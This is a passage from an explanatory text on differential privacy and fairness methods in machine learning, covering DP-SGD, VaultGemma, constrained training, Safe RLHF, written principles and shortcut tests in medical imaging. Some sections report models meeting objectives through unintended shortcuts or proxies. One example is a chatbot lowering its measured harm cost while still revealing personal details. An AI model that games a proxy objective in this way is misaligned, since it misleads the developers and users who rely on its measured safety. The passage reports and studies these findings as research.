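When ε is 0.1, the observer learns very little, while at 8 the formula allows the observer to be almost certain. These are upper limits, and known attacks often reveal much less. When Noor and colleagues trained models with ε at 3, 5 and 8, membership tests stayed close to chance in every case and they recovered none of the planted details. Such tests can give a developer some reassurance, but only the formula covers attacks that nobody has tried.

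The other number, δ, allows a small probability that the limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure could publish each person's record in full with probability δ, exposing about one person on average, and still meet the definition.

### Private training, step by step

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martin Abadi and colleagues described in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows.

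1. Decide what counts as one unit of data (a record, a passage of text, or everything about one person) and set ε and δ.
2. Choose a batch of examples at random.
3. Compute each example's gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change that would best reduce the model's error on that example.
4. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
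5. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the total, divide by the batch size and update the model.
6. Calculate the total privacy loss so far, and stop before it exceeds the limits.

Suppose C is 1 and three examples have gradients that point in the same direction, with lengths 0.4, 0.9 and 12. Before clipping, the third gradient makes up 90% of the sum. Afterwards its length is 1 and it makes up 43%. Clipping limits the third example's influence but does not hide it, so the noise in the fifth step is still necessary. Large batches help because patterns shared by many examples add up, while the noise stays the same size.

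The last step matters because privacy losses accumulate. If each of 100,000 updates had an ε of 0.001, simply adding them would give a total of 100, which is too high to give a useful guarantee. More careful calculations give much lower totals, partly because a randomly chosen batch leaves out most of the data. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) warns that different interpretations of the same calculation can produce substantially different values, so anyone who publishes an ε should also explain how they calculated it.

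### What recent private models give up

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 updates on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with σ = 0.614, and ran on 2,048 specialised chips. Google tested the model on about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation, but it detected some in every non-private Gemma model.

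The private model is much less accurate than Gemma 3, a non-private model of similar size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for Gemma 3 and 6.00 for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 39.09 against Gemma 3's 61.04. Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. Google says the private model performs roughly as well as non-private models from about five years earlier.

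Fine-tuning with privacy takes fewer resources but also reduces accuracy. Noor and colleagues compared ordinary training, clipping alone, and clipping with noise at ε = 5. The table gives the share of planted details they recovered and each model's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing gets about a third of the answers right.

| Model | Recovered: ordinary | Recovered: clipping | Recovered: private | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: clipping | Accuracy: private |
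|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 15.2% | 0% | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.7% | 28.8% | 0% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.3% | 9.1% | 0% | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 5.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

Clipping alone barely reduces performance but gives unreliable protection. Adding noise prevented every extraction, but it lowered performance by between 13 and 31 percentage points compared with ordinary training and left VaultGemma doing no better than guessing. The models were small and all used the same settings, so a developer who tuned private training separately might see a smaller drop.

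A model that has not learned a fact may also invent one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of their statements that the real articles supported. On scientific topics, it was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. When they fine-tuned another model on new articles about AI, it was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Private training spread the models' predictions over more possible next words, which may make wrong ones more likely.

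Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. Each frequency had only five facts, so these thresholds are rough, but the results fit Feldman's argument that limiting memorisation makes rare information harder to learn.

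Some of these drawbacks may shrink as methods improve. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, in two idealised language-learning tasks, differential privacy with a suitable δ does not slow the rate at which error falls as data increase. Developers may also be using stronger protection than they need. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that DP-SGD guards against someone who holds the model's parameters, although many companies let outsiders see only its answers. For those companies, protecting the answers could be enough, as long as nobody steals or publishes the model.

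### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what an output reveals about a person because their data was included, but not what it would reveal without their data. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premium. The smoker is harmed by an inference about their health, but the study would have reached the same conclusion if they had not taken part. Kearns and Roth make the same distinction between an individual's secrets and correlations in the population. A bank's differentially private model can likewise infer a sensitive fact about an applicant from patterns in other people's records.

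The unit of data also determines who is protected. If the bank treats each monthly payment as a separate record and sets ε = 1, the guarantee for a borrower with 12 payments is only ε = 12, under which an observer could be more than 99.99% certain. To protect each borrower, the bank should treat all of a borrower's data as one unit and clip their combined contribution.

Even that does not protect a secret that appears in many people's records, such as a telephone number in 50 customers' emails or a genetic condition that runs in a family. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and its guarantee counts identical sequences separately, so for seven copies an ε of 2 becomes 14. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, ε = 5 becomes 250 for a detail that appeared 50 times, so the formula guaranteed no protection. The attacks they tried recovered no such detail,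 which is encouraging but does not guarantee that other attacks would fail.

Private fine-tuning also does not erase any personal information that the model memorised during earlier training. Google gives this as a reason for training VaultGemma privately from the beginning.

The guarantee also covers only training data. A hospital's assistant could read a patient's file while answering a question and send the diagnosis to the patient's employer without breaching differential privacy. That disclosure would violate contextual integrity, the view that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* warns that someone might use a differential privacy guarantee to justify releasing a system without further review, even though the guarantee does not address fairness or whether the data represent the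 population.

### When privacy costs small groups more

Noise that barely changes a large group's statistics can badly distort a small group's. Suppose the bank publishes the approval rates of group A, with 900 applicants, and group B, with 100. To protect privacy, it adds Laplace noise, a common choice for counts, to each group's number of approvals, with ε = 0.1. Each count is then off by ten people on average, which is an error in the approval rate of 1.1 percentage points for group A and 10 points for group B.

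Similarly, in training, a small group provides fewer examples and so a weaker signal against the same noise. Clipping can weaken that signal further, because a model usually fits unusual examples less well, which makes their gradients longer. With a limit of 1, a typical gradient of length 0.5 is unaffected, while an unusual one of length 4 loses three quarters of its influence. Feldman's theory also implies that a model that cannot memorise rare cases will make more mistakes about them.

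In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that private training reduced accuracy more for groups and classes with less data, including darker-skinned faces in a system that classified gender. Later results are more mixed. Victor Hansen and colleagues found that privacy widened gaps between groups under ordinary training but narrowed them when the objective prioritised the worst-performing group. Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues found that gaps often shrank or hardly changed when developers chose a model design suited to private training. A gap may also shrink because noise has made predictions worse for everyone, which is called levelling down, so a developer needs to compare each group's accuracy with and without private training.

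Avoiding private training does not necessarily favour small groups either. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research on multilingual models which found that, among similar languages, those with less training data tend to be memorised more. The people who could lose the most accuracy from private training may therefore also need its protection most.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

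To compare approval rates by ethnicity, the bank has to know applicants' ethnicity or estimate it, as Meta did for its housing advertisements. It also needs recorded ethnicity to measure how much other inputs reveal about it, as Ceccon and colleagues did. Privacy law restricts the use of such data.

European law gives such tests a limited exception. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* permits developers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so the bank does not need this exception to test for bias on those attributes, although ordinary data protection rules still apply. For the special categories, the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

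- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
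- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The old exception covered only developers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers organisations that use those systems and developers and users of other AI systems and models, if the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require these additional organisations to test for bias.

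The regulation justifies the wider exception on the grounds that bias can also arise in lower-risk systems and from the way organisations use them, for example when a public authority scores applications for licences. According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had advised in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the reform weakens or complicates safeguards for sensitive data. The conditions are the same as before, so the main new risk is that more organisations are allowed to hold such data.

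The conditions also make some tests harder. Deleting the data after correcting a bias protects applicants, but the bank may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent the bank from giving an outside auditor the individual records. It could calculate exact rates internally and give the auditor only group totals with noise added. At ε = 0.1, the typical error for group B is 10 percentage points, which could hide a serious gap or create a false one. At ε = 1, the error falls to one point, which is small enough for the auditor to detect the 18-point gap in approvals from the earlier example, but the privacy guarantee for each applicant is weaker.

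## Adding the missing values to training: constraints, human feedback and written rules

Deleting sex from a bank's records does not change the objective used to train its lending model. Training still minimises average error, so it does not favour a model that treats men and women equally over one that does not. A bank that wants equal treatment might still start by deleting the column, because this is easy and some laws forbid decisions based directly on sex.

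### Hiding the sensitive attribute

Hiding an attribute from a model assumes that the other inputs do not reveal it and that they mean the same thing for every group. Both assumptions often fail. In Ceccon and colleagues' income data, for example, the other inputs predicted a person's gender with an AUC of 0.93.

Predictions can be biased when the same inputs mean different things for different groups. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students over their first three semesters. Although the only inputs were scores on nine entrance exams, three standard algorithms predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work.

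Suppose women with a certain set of scores go on to average 3.2, while men with the same scores average 2.9, and there are equal numbers of each. A model without access to gender does best by predicting 3.05 for everyone, which is 0.15 too low for the women and 0.15 too high for the men. Giving the model each student's gender would correct both predictions. Unfairness can have other causes, but in a case like this it comes from hiding the attribute.

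### Penalties and constraints

To give training a reason to respect a value, a developer can add a measure of it to the objective as a penalty:

minimise error + λ × gap

or set a limit on it, called a constraint:

minimise error, subject to gap ≤ τ

The gap might be the difference in approval rates between two groups. λ (lambda) is the penalty for each point of the gap, and τ (tau) is the largest gap the developer will accept. To use a penalty, the developer has to know the right value of λ, while a constraint requires only an acceptable limit τ, which is easier to discuss with a regulator.

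Sometimes no penalty weight gives the result the developer wants. Suppose the bank has three possible models and will accept a gap of up to 10 points.

| Model | Error | Gap | Total cost, λ = 0.1 | Total cost, λ = 0.2 | Total cost, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| B | 12.5% | 10 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| C | 14% | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

B is the most accurate model within the limit, but it never has the lowest total loss. A has the lowest when λ is below 0.2, and C does when λ is above 0.2. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien point out in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) that a developer cannot rule out this problem without knowing the trade-off near the limit, and learning that trade-off requires solving the constrained problem first.

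A common way to enforce a constraint is to let the price change during training. The price is then called a multiplier, and after each round the algorithm updates it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (gap − τ))

Here η (eta) is a step size. Suppose the bank's limit is 5 points, η is 0.1 and λ starts at zero.

| Round | Gap | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.1 × (18 − 5) = 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.1 × (9 − 5) = 0.4 | 1.7 |
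| 3 | 4 | 0.1 × (4 − 5) = −0.1 | 1.6 |

The penalty weight λ rises while the model violates the constraint and falls once the model meets it with room to spare, so accuracy again carries more weight in training. If λ never stops rising, the model probably cannot meet the constraint.

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with the multiplier method on a small task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. Among the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. With the same 20 values as step sizes, the multiplier method hit the target 15 times, with 84% accuracy. A finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

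Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. Raising the permitted gap from 5 points to 10 is a visible decision, whereas lowering the penalty weight λ can look like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. Neither method helps if the gap is a poor measure of fairness, since an optimiser can reduce the gap by making results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the other.

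### Turning a fairness rule into prices

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) found a way to impose fairness constraints using ordinary training software. They treat the problem as a game between a learner, which chooses models, and an auditor, which sets penalties for violating the constraints.

1. The auditor raises the prices on the fairness constraints that the latest model violates most.
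2. The software converts these prices into a cost for approving or refusing each person in the training data.
3. The learner trains a new model to minimise the total cost.
4. The game ends when neither side could gain much by changing its average choice so far.

The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. In the bank's example, using A for a randomly chosen half of the applicants and C for the rest gives an error of 12% and a gap of 10 points. This is better than B, but the outcome of some applications then depends on chance.

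For example, suppose the two groups are the same size and a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. The auditor has added 0.2 to the penalty for approving anyone in group A and subtracted 0.2 for group B. If an applicant has probability q of repaying, the expected penalty for refusing them is q. The expected penalty for approving them in group A is 1 − q + 0.2, which is lower than q when q is above 0.6. In group B, approving has the lower expected penalty when q is above 0.4, so the fairness constraint has given each group its own approval threshold.

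Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with others on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Nearly all the methods could greatly reduce the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy, and theirs generally did as well as the others or better. The largest relative increase in error was on the Dutch occupation data.

The method can enforce demographic parity or equalised odds, but not equal predictive value. Its guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because the possible error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records. For a group with 100 records, the possible error is about three times as large as for one with 900. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method to decisions with more than two outcomes.

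The method requires the sensitive attribute only during training, but in the experiments the models also received it as an input when making decisions. A model without that input needs another way to apply two thresholds.

### A shortcut to the constraint

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines models that must select both sexes at similar rates without seeing anyone's sex. Such a model can meet the constraint by favouring people with traits typical of the sex that would otherwise be selected less often.

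They demonstrated this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers had hired on experience alone, which averaged about 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which had no effect on hiring but was greater among women. A standard fairness method nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some less experienced men with long hair. This is a shortcut to satisfying the fairness constraint, because the model favoured a trait associated with women when the developers wanted to help women themselves.

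The same thing happened with real applications to a computer science master's programme. The researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, then applied the same method. Gender was hard to predict from the remaining inputs (AUC 0.59), but the constraint still changed some decisions according to whether an applicant's record was more typical of men or women. Five of the 43 applicants whom the model newly rejected were women, and all five had records more typical of men.

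*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how such a model also favours applicants from fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from fields with more men, such as machine learning. This could put women who enter male-dominated fields at a disadvantage, and so discourage a change that a university might want to promote.

Lipton and colleagues compared this approach with separate thresholds for each group. The table gives the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means parity. The thresholds in the last column give the same accuracy as the model without access to the attribute.

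| Dataset and attribute | No constraint | Constraint, attribute hidden | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing, marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default, gender | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departures, marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departures, marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

They prove that setting a separate threshold for each group gives the best possible accuracy for any required level of parity, if the predicted probabilities are correct. Separate thresholds also preserve the order within each group, so an experienced woman cannot lose her place to a less experienced woman with longer hair.

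Hiding the attribute is appealing in large part because the law may prevent a bank from using separate thresholds. Lipton and colleagues question whether this distinction matters much. If the other inputs fully reveal sex, a model can make exactly the same decisions whether or not sex is one of its inputs. Hiding it also gives developers a reason to collect inputs that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job, because these make the constraint easier to satisfy.

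### Adjusting decisions after training

Separate thresholds change a model's decisions without changing its training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that making adjustments after training can also be the better way to account for some mistakes being worse than others. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often train models with a heavier penalty for missed cases. The study weighted missed cases 99 times as heavily as false alarms, and compared using these weights during training with training without them and adjusting the predictions afterwards.

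The first procedure did worse on average in every test, even though it had trained on the weighted objective by which both procedures were judged. Adjusting afterwards reduced the weighted loss by 7% for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and by 27% for recognising ordinary images when the weights favoured cats. The quality of the final decisions improved less, by 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two other chest conditions.

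The explanation is that training teaches a model both to tell cases apart and to choose an answer. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to tell cases apart. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the best prediction under these weights is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

| True probability | Best weighted prediction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
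| 90% | 99.9% |

With weights, a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia and one with a 90% chance receive almost the same prediction. Distinguishing them hardly improves the score, so training does little to teach the model the difference. Without weights, the model has to learn it, and the hospital can then account for the harm of each kind of error by treating anyone whose predicted probability is above 1%.

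The adjustment is essential because unweighted predictions did much worse without it. Autor and colleagues also note that weights increase the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so weighted training might do better where cases are very easy to distinguish. They studied two applications and did not test fairness constraints, though they see a similarity with research that favours training an unconstrained predictor and then correcting its decisions.

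For the bank, the results of Lipton and Autor both support predicting repayment as accurately as possible and then choosing thresholds openly. This works only if the target is sound, the probabilities are accurate for each group, and the bank may use the attribute when it decides.

### Testing whether a constraint holds on new cases

A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on the next thousand applicants. Thomas and colleagues therefore require an algorithm to satisfy

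P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where g measures how far the finished model exceeds a limit on bad behaviour, and δ (delta) is the largest acceptable chance of failure. This δ is unrelated to the one in differential privacy. Such an algorithm splits its data in two, uses one part to choose a candidate model, and tests the candidate on the other. It releases the model only if it is confident that the limit holds. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

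Suppose the bank sets a limit of 5 points and wants 95% confidence that the gap is within it. On the held-out data, the approval rate for men exceeds the rate for women by 3 points, with a standard error (the typical error from chance) of 1.5 points. The upper bound is about 3 + 1.64 × 1.5 = 5.5 points, so the model fails even though the measured gap is within the limit. With four times as much test data, the standard error would halve, and the same measured gap would give an upper bound of about 4.2 points, so the model would pass.

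On the student data, this approach kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, compared with about 0.3 for the standard algorithms. In a related test with five definitions of fairness, two established methods each violated at least one: Fairlearn, which implements the approach of Agarwal and colleagues, and the method in Lipton's hair-length example.

Thomas and colleagues also simulated insulin treatment for diabetes. A standard algorithm's objective penalised dangerously low blood sugar, but the algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common. The penalty could not prevent this because the algorithm had only an estimate of each treatment's effects and chose the treatment with the best estimate. Thomas and colleagues' own algorithm never proposed a treatment that made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials.

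The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the test data, and some versions rely on approximations that work best with large samples. It covers only the harm that the user has defined. Developers can also defeat it by testing many models. If each unfair model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

### Learning from human ratings

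A chatbot's answers have no single probability to which a developer could apply a threshold. Developers instead rely on the reward models described earlier, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model usually scores answers so that

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.

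If raters give one overall preference, each of them has to decide how much a helpful but harmful answer is worth. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also asked whether each answer was safe in every one of 14 categories of harm. They used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model and the harmlessness data to train a cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. The chatbot then learned to maximise reward while keeping the average cost within a limit, using a multiplier like the bank's. After three rounds, human evaluators judged a small model, Alpaca-7B, more helpful and less harmful.

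Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be safe, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. An average can hide serious failures. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The method's test questions include categories for privacy and social bias, but its cost model gives one score for all harms. A chatbot could therefore reduce its average cost by becoming more polite while still revealing personal details.

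The cost model is also a proxy. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that it reacted to alarming words. One request was for help obtaining sensitive information from government databases. The response was a refusal that called the idea dangerous and unethical, and the cost model rated it unsafe. Training on rankings also forces the cost model to learn that one of two harmless answers is worse. Pandit and colleagues replaced the rankings with labels of safe or unsafe, and the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. People preferred the resulting answers in about 60% of comparisons.

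Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added the held-out test from Thomas's method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. None of 30 trained models exceeded the harm limit, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. Harm was also measured with the same cost model that guided the training. In a more independent check on 100 questions, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers less harmful than those of Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee weakens if users start asking different questions.

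Another approach leaves the trained model unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces an answer.

### Bias that ratings leave in place

Human ratings can also teach a model the raters' prejudices, or remove only the prejudices that raters notice. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. When asked about Black people directly, models trained on human feedback gave much more favourable descriptions. The training had reduced open prejudice but not prejudice about dialect.

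Reward models can contribute to unfairness. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them and found that they agreed with human preferences less often when texts were in African American English. The models also tended to score these texts lower and to favour replies in standard English, even when the user had written in the dialect. Training a chatbot to maximise these scores encourages the same preference.

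Raters can recognise an insult, but a single answer does not reveal bias linked to dialect or name, just as a single loan refusal does not. This bias therefore seldom affects the ratings. To find it, a developer has to change only the dialect or the name and compare the results.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down the values they want and use the text to train a model. Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model drafts an answer, criticises it according to a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and these comparisons replace human ratings of harm. In Anthropic's tests, people found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human ratings and about as helpful.

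Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, and reserves firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Claude is supposed to weigh many values, including individual privacy and equal treatment. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to discriminate illegally against their own users or to collect those users' data without authorisation.

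OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says that models should treat people consistently regardless of their demographic traits. It also says that models should refuse requests for private information, and that whether information is private depends partly on context. For instance, a model may give out a public official's office telephone number but not a personal one.

Written instructions can affect fairness. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked an older model, Claude 2, to make hypothetical decisions about loans, jobs and housing while they varied the person's age, race and gender. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal greatly reduced the differences. But they added the statement to the prompt and did not train the model on it, and the effect may not hold in realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that similar instructions worked in simple hiring tests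 but failed once they added details such as a description of the company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Suppressing the models' internal representations of race and gender worked better than the instructions.

Principles also conflict, and the text may not specify which takes priority. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. The models' responses differed substantially on over 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models also violated OpenAI's own specification much more often on the requests that caused the most disagreement. With written principles, developers don't have to reduce fairness to a formula, but training still requires a score. If that score comes from another model judging whether an answer respects privacy, the chatbot can learn to satisfy that model's interpretation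 of the principle.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

A common objection to all these methods is that they make models less accurate. In one sense this has to be true, because the most accurate model within a fairness limit cannot beat the most accurate model without one, if both are chosen from the same set of models using the same data and measure of accuracy.

Cofone (2025), in a draft of *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always measured against the outcome someone chose to predict. If that outcome is a biased stand-in for what the model is meant to predict, a fairness constraint can make the model better at predicting the real target even as its measured accuracy falls.

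The hiring example from earlier shows when this works. The model that predicted appraisals perfectly selected 50 men and 30 women and missed 20 good employees, all of them women, so its real accuracy across the 200 people was 90%. Demographic parity would require it to select 20 more women.

| How the model chooses 20 more women | Accuracy on appraisals | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 90% |
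| All 20 are good employees | 90% | 100% |
| 10 are good employees | 90% | 90% |
| At random from the remaining 70 | 90% | about 86% |

The fairness constraint improves real accuracy only if more than half of the additional women are good employees. It does not identify the women whom the managers underrated, so the result depends on whether the model can identify them from its other inputs. All three ways of choosing have the same accuracy on the appraisals, so the company would need better evidence to tell them apart.

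Cofone also argues that fairness and accuracy cannot conflict when the definition of fairness includes accuracy, as equalised odds does. This does not follow, because a model can equalise its error rates by making more errors for the group it predicted better. His broader claim, that there is no general trade-off, is sounder. Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the measured loss of accuracy is often small, and where the target is biased, it may not be a real loss.

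## Testing whether a trained model relies on a shortcut

A model can satisfy both its objective and its fairness constraint in a way its developers would reject, as the hiring model that favoured long hair did. Ordinary test scores seldom reveal such shortcuts, so developers need separate tests. Many of these tests come from medical imaging.

The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals by a metal token dates from 2018. Researchers later found skin cancer models that reacted to surgeons' ink marks, Covid-19 detectors that relied on text markers in X-rays, and brain-scan models whose results depended on the make of scanner. People can see ink and text, but in 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which human experts could not do. Looking at the images alone would therefore not reveal a shortcut based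 on race.

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays, but suspects that the model uses the patient's sex as a shortcut. The simplest tests for this need only the model's predictions, while others need access to its internal workings or its training.

### Breaking results down by group and site

Comparing a model's accuracy for men and women can miss a shortcut based on sex. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect effusions, using 10,000 X-rays chosen so that nearly all the women had an effusion and nearly all the men did not. The table shows how a rule that used only sex would perform on patients with the same mix of sex and effusion.

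| | Patients | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Women with an effusion | 4,975 | 100% |
| Women without | 25 | 0% |
| Men with an effusion | 25 | 0% |
| Men without | 4,975 | 100% |

The rule is equally accurate for women and men, at 99.5%. Its errors become clear only when the results are broken down by both sex and diagnosis: it is wrong about every woman without an effusion and every man with one. Researchers call the lowest accuracy among these groups the worst-group accuracy. A random test set of 1,000 such patients would contain only about five from the two rare groups, so the hospital would have to look for more patients from those groups.

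Breaking down a model's results by treatment can be just as informative. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, a common treatment, and 0.77 for those without one, who still needed a diagnosis.

Results should also be reported separately for each hospital. In their study of the pneumonia detector, John Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on combined data from two systems, because pneumonia was much more common in one of them. Within either system, the same ranking would have an AUC of 0.5.

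If the effusion model passes, it is about equally accurate for the groups the hospital checked, on patients like those in the test. It may still use a shortcut that works equally well in every group. A failure does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, since effusions could be harder to see in one group, or doctors could have labelled that group's X-rays less carefully.

### Moving the model to data where the cue fails

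A more direct test uses patients for whom the suspected cue no longer predicts the diagnosis. Achara and colleagues tested their effusion model on 1,000 X-rays in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated. With ResNet50, a common type of network, accuracy averaged over patients with and without an effusion was 65.6%, but accuracy in the worst of the four groups defined by sex and diagnosis was 25.9%. A second model, trained on X-rays with equal numbers in each group, had a much higher worst-group accuracy, so the difficulty of the task does not explain the first model's low score.

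A test is more demanding if it reverses the relation between the shortcut and the label. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, studied models that detect Alzheimer's disease from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. They first found that models could identify sex and race from the scans, using three datasets and two types of network. The F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group, were around 0.9 for sex. For race, they were 0.97 to 0.99 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants, of whom there were far fewer.

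The researchers then built training sets in which most patients with Alzheimer's were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, and reversed this pattern in the test sets. The models performed significantly worse than models whose training and test sets had similar proportions, especially at recognising the disease. Accuracy mostly fell for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that had been rare in training, as it would if the models were using sex to predict the diagnosis.

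The drop for race was smaller, and its cause is less clear. There were too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance. The researchers acknowledge that one network may have seen too few Black patients with Alzheimer's to learn to recognise the disease in them. A lack of examples and a shortcut can produce the same fall in accuracy, but fixing a lack of examples requires more data, while changing the balance of the data may be enough to fix a shortcut.

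A model that passes does not need this cue to do well on the new data, but it may still rely on another cue that both datasets share. For example, if two hospitals both use portable machines to X-ray their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable X-rays will appear to work at both.

### Changing only the cue

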